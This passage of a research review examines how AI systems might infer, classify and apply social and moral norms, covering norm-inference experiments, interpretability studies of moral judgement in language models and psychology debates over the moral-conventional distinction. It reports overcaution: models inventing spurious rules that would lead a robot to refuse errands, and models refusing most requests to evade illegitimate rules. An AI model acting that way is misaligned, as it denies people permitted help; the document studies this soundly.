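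The models also invented rules that nobody followed or enforced. 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote down at the end of its 200 steps were spurious. In one case it correctly described the shape of the queue, then wrongly added that agents had to stay out of certain zones around the queue and the doorways. A robot with such beliefs might not offend anyone, but it would take long detours and might refuse errands for no reason.

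### Would it be enough to ask?

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. In practice, a host or a colleague could often state the rule in a sentence. Asking one question, such as "Do I have to start with a sonnet?", would also show whether a behavior is a norm or a quirk. *Reading the Room* excluded such help to study inference alone, so its low scores are a poor guide to how an assistant would fit in among people who are willing to explain.

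A newcomer could also find out by experiment. In the debate about the lightning bolt, it could include all four features and then leave out one at a time. If the group enforces only one of them, this would identify the norm within three rounds, with at most one refusal. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should assess whether a response would have been sanctioned if it had lacked a given behaviour. Experimenting works for the lightning bolt, but the robot waiter must not learn about allergies this way because a mistake could harm a customer.

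Asking works only if the newcomer suspects there is a rule, and the newcomer with only a memory apparently didn't. When asked, people also leave out rules they take for granted, especially prohibitions, and sometimes describe rules that nobody enforces.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) studied this last problem. An agent based on GPT-4 joins a simulated village where "chieftains" announce which fruit everyone should pick. In one experiment the villagers follow only one of several chieftains, and in another they ignore the only chieftain. Before the agent acts, its module predicts whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise the action. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match those of the villagers. If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, three mismatches would reduce it to an eighth.

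With several chieftains, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while an agent without it often failed to. The module also helped the agent disregard the chieftain whom everyone ignored, but only if enough villagers were there to criticise the agent. It often obeyed that chieftain when there was one villager but almost never when there were five. Sarkar and colleagues repeated each trial only three times. The chieftains stated their rules openly and the villagers' criticisms explained what was wrong, so the agent had to decide whom to believe rather than discover an unstated rule. A machine that asks people about their norms would also need to decide whom to believe.

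Asking members about their rules is least useful in groups that don't want to explain a rule, perhaps because it exists to keep outsiders out, and in groups whose rules change quickly. An AI agent that visits thousands of online forums also can't question the members of each one. In these cases it would help to ask when possible, then check the answer against what members do and what they punish.

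A language model could do the first part of that check by proposing possible rules, including ones that people mention. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models this way, to supply initial beliefs about norms. A separate Bayesian program could then update the probability of each rule after every observation, so 173 counterexamples would lower a rule's probability. The program would still need an estimate of what people want, and it would have to count an unpunished omission as evidence against a rule.

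## Do language models distinguish moral rules from other norms?

A robot waiter that has worked out which rules its guests enforce still has to know what would make it acceptable to break each one. If it runs on a language model, the model could distinguish the rule about the serving side from the rule about peanut sauce in three ways. It could label the rules correctly when asked. It could judge violations of them differently, for example by accepting the host's permission to change sides but not to serve the sauce. Or it could use separate internal mechanisms for moral judgements. A model that does one of these may not do the others. It might label both rules correctly and still break both once the host gave permission, or it might give the right answer about each rule while using the same mechanism for every judgement.

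### One label for rude and cruel

The first researchers to train models on right and wrong mostly ignored the distinction between moral rules and other norms. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, covered social and moral norms together. A year later, the Allen Institute for AI combined it with four other datasets to train Delphi, a model that judges any action a user describes. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that the combined data held 1.7 million judgements and that Delphi sorts its verdicts into three classes, good (1), discretionary (0) and bad (−1). On that scale, wearing a T-shirt to a funeral and robbing someone at gunpoint could both score −1, even though the mourners could permit the T-shirt and the robbery would be wrong whoever permitted it.

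Delphi went online in October 2021. Users began posting its bad judgements almost immediately, and its developers updated it to prevent racist and sexist ones. Fraser and colleagues then gave it standard morality questionnaires. It ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, and it rejected every case of harming someone for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi tended to reflect the morals of the groups its annotators came from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes those annotators as mostly educated crowd workers in the United States.

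Delphi's deeper problem is that it predicts what people would say, which better annotators would not have changed. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this with predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The comparison is fair for moral rules but not for conventions. If everybody at a dinner expects plates from the left, then left is the correct side, so predicting what people expect gives the right answer. Training a model to predict popular verdicts on everything therefore treats every norm as something popular opinion can settle. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) leaned towards that view, citing research which suggests that moral norms depend largely on what people perceive as common convention.

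### Naming the standard

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide the best evidence on labelling in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, although they mainly study the mechanisms behind the judgements. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ only in one to three words or word pieces, which make one version worse by some standard.

| Standard | Better version | The worse version begins with |
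|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking |
| Epistemic (evidence and reasoning) | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting |

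Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept 227. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other four standards, and 40 were descriptive pairs, such as good and bad harvests, in which nobody's conduct is at issue.

The researchers showed the phrases to 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. After five example sentences, each model had to continue "[phrase] is a matter of". Each model's most probable answer among the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much larger models can probably do this too, since Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed a test against the human ratings before the researchers used them to check additional pairs.

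The task was easier than real life because the researchers dropped 15 pairs that seemed to involve another standard as much as the intended one. A pair about mocking a guest's stammer at dinner, which is both rude and cruel, might well have been dropped. The labels also describe only what an act is about, so a model that classes greeting the host as manners may still be unable to tell whether the host can excuse guests from doing it.

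### Turiel's questions, mostly unasked

Turiel's questions about whether an act would still be wrong if the authority allowed it, or if it happened elsewhere, would test this directly. Studies that put these questions to language models are hard to find. *ZenGen* (2026), a benchmark of social reasoning, includes a task that draws on Turiel's categories but combines them with two other theories of moral judgement.

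Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used suitable items but asked a different question. They took ten violations from earlier psychological research, five moral (including armed robbery and shooting a dog) and five conventional (including eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral). GPT-4 and a class of undergraduates explained why each act was or wasn't wrong. Then 286 American adults compared GPT-4's answers with the best student answers, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

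The adults preferred GPT-4's answers overall, and more strongly for moral violations (median 0.90 on a scale that runs to 5) than for conventional ones (0.40). Once they knew a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it 73% of the time for conventional violations and 70% for moral ones. These figures measure how people respond to GPT-4's explanations, not whether GPT-4 distinguishes moral from conventional violations. The comparison between the two kinds of violation is also uneven, because the researchers favoured student answers that gave at least one moral reason. For the T-shirt at the funeral, that would favour students who treated clothing as a moral matter.

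Two studies give indirect evidence on how models would answer the question about other places. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models outperformed nearly all individual people at this task. But a model can predict the typical answer without knowing how answers vary. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey averages from different societies. The correlation between the two across societies was below 0.30 for 49 to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model. A model that underestimates how much manners vary is likely to judge table manners in another country by the customs of the people who wrote most of its training data.

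*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) is the closest test of the role of authority. It examined requests for help in evading rules that don't deserve obedience, combining five kinds of reason for breaking a rule with 19 kinds of authority. Across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4% of the requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases but usually still declined to help. A rule that gets its force from an authority should lose that force when the authority is illegitimate, so the refusals could mean that the models were treating such rules more like moral ones. Alternatively, safety training may have made them wary of any request to get around a rule. Either way, a model's ability to explain what is wrong with a rule doesn't reliably predict whether it will insist on the rule.

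Liga and colleagues also measured how firmly models judge each kind of violation. They ended each phrase with "is" or "is morally", added up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "good", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones to get a score. The gap between the scores of a phrase's two versions, which can't exceed 2, measures how strongly the model favors the better one.

| Median gap | Moral pairs | Other norms | Descriptive pairs |
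|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase ends in "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Phrase ends in "is" | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Without the word "morally", the models preferred comforting a child to mocking one only slightly more strongly than they preferred good manners or a good harvest. But this gap measures how reliably a model chooses an approving or disapproving word, not how serious it considers the violation, and people call both cruelty and a forgotten tent "bad". A finer test used 23 "twins", which changed only who would suffer, such as a driver leaving either a child's seat belt or their own unfastened. Models judged harm to others more strongly than harm to oneself in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none.

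Anyone who puts Turiel's questions to a model will need to ask them in several forms. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. A model might therefore accept the host's permission when the host tells the story but reject it when a guest does.

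### Copying one head at a time

To find out which parts of a model produce a verdict, Liga and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one run into another. They applied it to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The smallest Llama model has 512 of them. For each pair of phrases, the method works as follows:

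1. Run the model on the worse version, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", and record its score.
2. Run it on the better version and save the output of each head.
3. Run the worse version again with one head's output replaced by the saved one. The change in the score is that head's effect, *e*.
4. Repeat this for every head, then calculate each head's share of the total:

share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / Σ|*e*|

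For example, if copying one head changes the score by 0.02 and the effects of all the heads add up to 0.40, that head's share is 5%. Comparing raw effects instead of shares would make almost the whole model look specialized for morality, because 86 to 100% of heads in the models without instruction tuning had larger raw effects on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones.

The researchers had used a separate set of moral pairs to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed to respond especially to morality. If so, these heads should have had a larger share of the effect when the model judged a moral case, such as mocking a child, than when it judged a case under another norm, such as avoiding a host. But their share was no larger for moral pairs. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of their share for moral pairs to their share for other norms averaged 1.00 (97.5% confidence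 interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference, and the ratio stayed in that range when they compared morality with each of the other standards separately.

They also disabled the ten heads by replacing each head's output with its average. This weakened the preference for the better version about as much on other norms as on moral ones.

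| How the prompt asks for a verdict | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally", after two example sentences | 23% | 28% |
| "is", after the same sentences | 18% | 21% |
| "is", with no examples | 24% | 22% |
| A question asking whether the act is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| "is socially", with no examples | 37% | 35% |

Disabling ten random heads removed only about 3% in the third of these prompts. The result also held for 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, where disabling the chosen heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

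The heads seem to belong to a general mechanism for telling good from bad, and are not specific to norms. Without the word "morally", their share was the same when the pair was about winning or losing a raffle, which involves no judgement of anyone's conduct.

Most of the preference survives without these ten heads, so specifically moral heads might exist elsewhere. To look for them, the researchers selected new heads using half of the moral pairs and tested those heads on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, but heads selected in the same way for the other norms favoured those norms by 1.01. The selection procedure by itself would therefore produce about the same slight preference.

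### Where the difference does show up

The models' hidden states still encode which standard applies, even when the prompt doesn't ask. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at each word, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues found the direction associated with moral words, then removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and other verdicts less or not at all.

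The category of a norm has some influence on the verdict, but apparently not much. The test may understate this influence, because a model may still hold the same information elsewhere after researchers remove one direction in one layer.

Some model components that seem to detect moral content mostly respond to moral vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state down into a few features from a large learned set. In one study, the features that had separated moral from neutral prompts were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral phrase. When the word "morally" was removed, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. A safety monitor that relied on such features could miss a robbery described without moral language.

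### Moral foundations inside models

Other researchers have used Moral Foundations Theory to look for differences within morality. The theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and, following Turiel, included breaches of convention as a control. They found a direction for each foundation by averaging a model's hidden states over about 200 scenarios and subtracting the average for contrasting scenarios. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

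All five moral foundations were distinguishable from the conventional baseline in all seven models without instruction tuning, so models learn the difference from ordinary text. The separation was sometimes slight. The researchers report only that every score exceeded 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Later training made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in a Qwen model.

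Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate detector for each of six moral foundations in three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The detectors' directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. But the detectors learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, not from rude ones. The similarity could reflect emotional charge, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, and breaches of etiquette might carry that charge too.

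These results are compatible with the shared heads, because a hidden state can contain the information that an act is immoral rather than impolite even if the same heads turn both into "bad". Yu and colleagues also showed that adding a foundation's direction to the hidden state shifts a model's answers to a morality questionnaire almost in proportion to the amount added. They didn't measure how this affects judgements about manners, but Liga and colleagues ran a test of that kind. When they added the direction that separates moral phrases from other normative ones, models became more likely to call a matter moral and also rated every kind of phrase less favourably.

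Models' answers vary by moral foundation. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with the Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Larger models differed more from the human answers than smaller models from the same company. Turiel's moral domain centres on harm and justice, so this is some evidence that models give that domain priority. However, the scenarios don't test whether permission would excuse a violation.

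### What a shared circuit means for behaviour

A model could use the same circuit for etiquette and morality and still treat a breach of etiquette differently from a moral wrong. The heads process whatever is in the prompt, including the host's permission, so they could produce "fine" for serving from the right with permission and "wrong" for serving the peanut sauce with permission. None of the phrase pairs tests this. A shared circuit also doesn't show that a model's morality is fake. Some psychologists think that people, too, use one general capacity for moral and other norms. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem" raised by Haas and colleagues, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Whether commitments are stable depends on how verdicts hold up under pressure.

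The evidence for the circuit is also weaker for choices than for verdicts. When models had to choose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B, disabling the heads did more damage than disabling any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other norms. This weakness matters for a robot waiter, which mostly has to choose what to do. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and even the instruction-tuned models completed sentences outside their usual chat format. Yu and colleagues studied models of up to 70 billion parameters but didn't test whether moral and conventional judgements use the same heads.

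Developers who change one kind of judgement in a model may therefore change another. Weakening these heads to make an assistant less strict about manners would probably weaken its objections to theft as well. Fine-tuning it for the same purpose might have the same side effect, although none of these studies tested that. A developer could check by asking the model about theft before and after the change.

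*Position* (2026) argues that researchers have studied which values models express much more than whether models identify and apply moral norms correctly. Turiel's questions would help fill that gap. A good study would vary the host's permission and the location, and test the model's actions as well as its answers. It would also need conventional violations as serious as the moral ones, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. Otherwise a model could pass by ranking acts by how much harm they do, without identifying which rules an authority can change.

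## Is the line between moral rules and conventions firm enough to guide an AI system?

Asking a language model Turiel's questions would show whether its answers resemble people's. That helps a designer only if people's answers follow a stable pattern, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether they do. If people always treated rules against harm as binding everywhere, regardless of what any authority allowed, and all other rules as local, a machine could sort rules by checking whether breaking them harms someone.

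### Hair-pulling and talking in class

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children go through a stage of confusing morality with convention. Turiel, Judith Smetana and other researchers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls social domain theorists, challenged this view. In their interviews, the interviewer tells a child about a familiar violation, such as pulling someone's hair or talking in class without being called on. The interviewer asks Turiel's questions about authority and place, and also asks how serious the violation is and what justifies the rule.

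Kelly and colleagues, critics of this tradition, call its findings impressive. Participants considered acts like hair-pulling more serious than acts like talking in class. They said the former would be wrong anywhere, even if a teacher allowed them, and explained why by citing harm, justice or rights. They gave the opposite answers about the latter. Researchers found much the same pattern in children as young as three and a half, in Ijo communities in Nigeria, in the Virgin Islands, among preschoolers in Hong Kong and among autistic children. Psychopaths are the best-known exception.

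This is good evidence that, from an early age, people in many places treat some rules differently from others. But almost all the harmful acts in these studies were ones a child might commit in a schoolyard. Researchers used such examples even when interviewing imprisoned psychopathic murderers.

### Harmless acts that people call wrong everywhere

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked about acts with no victim, such as privately cleaning a toilet with the national flag or masturbating with a dead chicken. Kelly and colleagues report that participants of low socioeconomic status in Brazil and the United States judged these to be serious moral violations. Nisan (1987) interviewed children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave most of the "moral" answers about mixed-sex bathing and even about calling a teacher by his first name, a standard example of a conventional violation.

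Shaun Nichols found that people can also treat a violation as moral in some respects and conventional in others. American college students said that disgusting table manners were serious and would be wrong even if an authority allowed them, but didn't say they would be wrong everywhere. So a machine that learns that spitting at the table is wrong even if the host allows it can't infer that people in other countries object to it.

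One defence of the domain theorists is that people who condemn "harmless" acts see harm in them. Royzman (2011) describes earlier work on two such acts, spitting at a dinner table and incest between siblings. Whether people treated them as moral matters depended more on their thoughts about harm than on negative feelings. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats harm as something people perceive intuitively.

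This reply preserves the link between harm and morality, but makes it much less useful to a machine. If harm includes anything people perceive as harmful, the machine can't recognise a moral rule by checking whether someone was injured. It first has to learn what the people around it perceive as harmful, which differs between communities.

### Harmful acts that people excuse

Kelly and colleagues tested the other half of the claim, that harm makes people treat a rule as moral. They recruited 1,635 adults online, and each read one pair of scenarios. In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive pupil who keeps hitting other children. The law and the principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other.

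| Harmful act | Called it OK when an authority forbade it | Called it OK when no authority forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

In another pair, an officer on a cargo ship gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. *On the Morality of Harm*, a follow-up by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, reports that roughly 10% of participants accepted this when the story was set in 2004 and 50% when it was set 300 years earlier. So at least about 40% must have changed their answer between the two versions.

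These results refute the claim that people always treat harmful violations as wrong everywhere, regardless of what an authority says. But they don't show that people lack this tendency. In four of the six cases in the table, most participants rejected the act even when no authority forbade it. Participants also judged slavery similarly across times and places, with 11% calling it OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. The whipping question is ambiguous too. Participants read that almost everyone at the time thought whipping was appropriate, so some who said it was "OK for Mr. Williams" may have been excusing the man rather than the practice.

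Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza, whose position is close to Turiel's, replied that people treat a harmful violation as moral if they think it involves injustice or violates somebody's rights, and that harm alone isn't enough. They also repeated part of the study with samples a fifth to a sixth as large. In their version, 16% of participants condemned present-day whipping but accepted whipping in the past, compared with 41% in the original. The two studies found identical percentages for commando training.

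Stich and colleagues answered that some rights are local too. Fifteen-year-olds in New Zealand, for example, had the right to a driving licence, which parliament could take away. Sousa and colleagues must therefore mean rights that hold everywhere and that nobody can suspend. But it follows logically that anyone who thinks an act violates such a right will say it is wrong everywhere, no matter who permits it, even if the act harms no one. This logic is sound, but the appeal to rights still gives designers a useful idea. People care about whether an act wrongs someone as well as whether it hurts, and the two can differ, as when a dentist hurts patients without wronging them.

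### One psychology for every norm?

If harm doesn't reliably distinguish moral rules from conventions, the mind may not have separate systems for them. Sripada and Stich proposed a general psychology of norms, which *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) compares with Turiel's approach. In their model, people learn the norms of their community and acquire motives to comply with them and to punish those who don't. The same system can handle a rule about feathers and a rule about murder, which would explain why people can feel strongly about either.

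Brain-scan evidence is compatible with this model. White, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates of conventional and harm/welfare-based moral decision-making*, scanned 23 people while they judged violations of moral rules and of conventions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* cites the study as evidence that the same brain regions respond to both. But this overlap doesn't show that people can't tell the two apart, just as shared circuits don't show this for language models. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, goes further and uses research from several fields to question whether moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement.

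Psychologists may also have drawn the line in the wrong place. Southwood, in an article in *Mind*, argues that neither the form of a principle (such as whether it holds everywhere) nor its content (such as whether it concerns harm) separates moral from conventional judgements. He distinguishes them instead by how far they rest on social practices. For example, two guests could object to a waiter serving with bare hands, one because nobody does that here and the other because of the germs. Only the first objection rests on a social practice. On this approach, a machine would need to record people's reasons for a rule, because the rule itself would be neither moral nor conventional.

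### Behaviour as completing a pattern

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of human decision-making that has no separate moral faculty. People choose what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model generates its next words. In effect, they work out what kind of situation they face and what kind of person they are, then ask themselves, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

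In an example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Seeing them brings back memories, such as that she is hungry and likes apples, and a predictive network continues the story with "Alice eats the apple". If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is more likely to eat the banana. The model does not calculate a reward. The researchers consider even weighing expected benefits to be a learned practice, which people follow when it is appropriate.

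They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Suppose a waiter remembers many dinners where the staff served from the left, and an experimenter could rewrite a fraction *f* of those memories so that the staff served from the right. The waiter is sensitive to convention if rewriting more memories makes serving from the right more likely:

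*f* < *f*′ ⇒ P(right | fraction *f* rewritten) < P(right | fraction *f*′ rewritten)

This is a looser definition than Lewis's, because it doesn't require that people prefer to do what the others do.

A sanction, in their theory, is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. It also influences people who only hear about it. Complaining to a friend about the prime minister's conduct changes what the friend expects of prime ministers, even if the prime minister never hears it. The formal definition covers any socially caused information that changes which of two actions a person is more likely to take. This is too broad because it includes a cook telling a waiter that the fish has run out, which changes what the waiter offers without expressing disapproval of anything.

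Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern must have "generic" scope, meaning it operates among strangers and not just within a family. Only the sanctioning has to be conventional, not the behaviour itself. The 2024 paper gives the example of skilful woodworking, which people praise, but craftsmen also practise it because it makes things stable. Similarly, a waiter has a reason to keep peanut sauce away from an allergic guest whatever other waiters do, but precedent shapes how people react to a waiter who doesn't.

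### Norms that people can and can't put into words

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law, precisely, and it guides them when they recall it. They follow an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state it exactly. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. In a language model, the equivalent distinction is between an instruction in the prompt and a habit in the trained weights.

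When an implicit norm conflicts with an explicit one, people in private usually follow the implicit one. This would explain what Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that cleaning a toilet with the flag is wrong although they can't say why. They have an implicit norm against it, but also an explicit norm that harmless and fair acts are permissible.

The 2024 paper uses the same idea to explain why moral rules feel unconditional: they are the implicit norms that people have absorbed most deeply. This is hard to accept, because conversational distance is as deeply ingrained as any norm, yet few people would call it wrong that Japanese people sit farther apart than Venezuelans. Many people also regard the rule against murder as unconditional, although they can state it explicitly. Repetition may explain why people follow a norm automatically, but not why they refuse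 to make exceptions for other countries.

### Arbitrary, but not indifferent

On this theory, moral norms are arbitrary too. Like all norms, they depend on sanctioning. Precedent sustains patterns of sanctioning, and different precedents could have led people to sanction something else. Calling an act immoral adds a claim that the norm is especially important and applies widely, and the 2024 paper treats this claim as a further sanction.

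But "arbitrary" here means only that the norm could have been different, not that people don't care which norm they have. A particular word became a slur by historical accident, but using it is still a serious offence. The 2024 paper also mentions religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. The alternatives don't have to be equally good, either. Slavery was arbitrary in this sense, because societies could have done without it, but the difference mattered greatly to the people they enslaved.

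Leibo and colleagues concede that some norms, such as those critical for cooperation, are probably not arbitrary. So although their argument shows that a community can come to enforce almost anything, it doesn't show that all norms are equally good.

### When a community approves of cruelty

If "wrong" means only "what a community sanctions", an AI system in a slaveholding society has no ground for objecting to slavery. The definition of a convention-sensitive actor makes this problem worse because it exempts no action. Such an actor would become more likely to serve allergens to allergic guests if enough of its memories showed waiters doing so.

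Leibo and colleagues give three answers. In the 2024 paper, they deny that "appropriate" means "morally good", citing slavery as something people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. In both papers, they add that norms change, and that reformers often appeal to identity, to the kind of people they and their listeners want to be. In the 2024 paper, they also consider the possibility that some norms, such as minimising harm, are universal because no society could survive without them, but they take no position on this.

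The denial means that the theory doesn't endorse slavery, but it gives an AI system no standard to use instead of appropriateness. A system built today would reject slavery by present standards, while one built by slaveholders would accept it, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the first. The point about reform explains how a minority can win, but not which minorities should, since people have also defended segregation by appealing to who they are. Survival is the weakest candidate for a standard, because slaveholding societies lasted for centuries.

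The theory could still be right about how people behave. A designer could even use it by giving an AI system an answer to "What kind of person am I?" that rules out helping a slaveholder. But the designer would have to get that answer from somewhere other than the local pattern of sanctions.

### Tests that don't need the line

A designer can avoid the dispute by having the system check directly for the things that make some violations worse than others. It can check whether an act would harm anyone other than the person who chose it, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the people affected have agreed to it. The system can apply these checks to any rule without first deciding whether the rule is moral.

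Suppose the host at the robot waiter's dinner spills wine and tells the robot to mop it up with an old national flag. Using a flag this way is a contested taboo, since many participants described by Haidt, Koller and Dias would presumably object even if nobody else saw it.

| Act | Harm to others | Could anyone undo it? | Have those affected agreed? | What the waiter should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
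| Serve from the right where guests expect the left | A bumped sleeve | Yes | They can, once somebody tells them | Follow local habit, and switch once the guests know |
| Talk during a toast | A little, to the speaker and listeners | Partly; the speaker can start again | No | Stay silent unless there is a more serious reason to speak |
| Serve peanut sauce to an allergic guest | Severe | Perhaps not | No | Refuse, whoever gives the order |
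| Mop up wine with the host's flag | None in private; offence if guests see it | The flag will wash, but guests will remember | The host has; the guests haven't | Offer a towel; use the flag only in private and if the host insists |

To apply the harm test, the machine should identify a specific person and how the act would leave them worse off. If people perceive harm in whatever they condemn, asking guests whether an act is "harmful" may only reveal whether they disapprove of it. The test also misses wrongs that are too small to notice one at a time, such as dropping litter, so the machine still needs to check what would happen if everyone did the same.

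Reversibility indicates how bad a mistake would be, not whether an act is wrong. Locking a guest in the cloakroom for an hour is plainly wrong even though it is reversible, and many irreversible acts, such as cutting a birthday cake, are harmless. The test is most useful when the robot is unsure. If it doesn't know what is in the sauce, it can hold the plate back while it asks the kitchen, because it can still serve the food later but can't undo the harm once the guest has eaten it.

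The consent test replaces Turiel's question about authority with the question of whether the people who would bear the consequences agree to them. The host can't accept an allergic reaction on a guest's behalf. Some of Kelly and colleagues' results fit this test. When no authority forbade it, far more participants accepted rough treatment of commandos, who usually volunteer, than of prisoners. But the scenarios differ in other ways too, and 44% accepted the spanking of a child who hadn't agreed to it, so consent can't be all that mattered to the participants. A designer doesn't have to follow them in weighing things other than consent.

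Checking for consent also identifies some wrongs that the harm test misses. The 2024 paper quotes a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about a woman staying at a friend's home. While looking for something to read, she skips the friend's diaries. Reading them might never have harmed the friend, but the friend hadn't agreed to it. A robot that finds a diary in the cloakroom should leave it closed for the same reason.

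A designer who adopts these tests takes a side in the argument that Haidt, Koller and Dias started. Someone who thinks it wrong to mop the floor with a flag, even when nobody sees, will say that the tests leave out what matters most, respect for what the flag stands for. The waiter can often avoid the disagreement by fetching a towel, but if the host insists on using the flag, the host is right according to the tests.

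In return, the machine has a reason to reject a cruel custom even when the neighbours enforce it. Slavery does severe harm, nobody can give back the lost years, and the enslaved haven't agreed to it. Customs whose victims say they accept them are harder to judge, because people may agree only to avoid punishment. A machine should find out what happens to people who refuse before it counts someone's agreement as consent. The theory of appropriateness is useful here because it concerns who sanctions whom.

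## Should AI systems follow the norms a community enforces rather than values fixed in training?

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast also make who sanctions whom central to their theory of social order. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they ask how a group could keep order if no government forced anyone to obey. They propose that a classification institution announces what is punishable and ordinary members do the punishing, so people comply to avoid punishment.

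Hadfield says in AI2050's *Community Perspective* that "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," meaning that values are a pattern people sustain by reacting to one another. If so, a developer who fixes values in training gives the machine a snapshot of something that keeps changing.

### Two restaurants and a fishmonger

The model has two buyers and a seller, such as two restaurants that buy from the same fishmonger every week. He sometimes gets a chance to save money at the expense of one of them. The restaurants can punish him only by refusing to buy for a week, and this deters him only if both restaurants join. Neither restaurant cares about the other, and each loses a week's profit by boycotting.

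The two chefs also disagree about what counts as cheating. One accepts yesterday's catch as fresh and the other calls it fraud, and neither knows the other's standards. The institution solves this problem by classifying deliveries for everyone. If it rules that yesterday's fish isn't fresh, both chefs know when to boycott and the fishmonger knows not to sell it as fresh.

A chef will join in only if the institution's rulings match her own standards often enough. Let *V* be what a delivery is worth to her, *P* its price, *θ* the weekly chance of a delivery she considers worthless, and *δ* the weight of next week's profit relative to this week's. If *r* is the share of those bad deliveries that the institution also condemns, boycotting pays when

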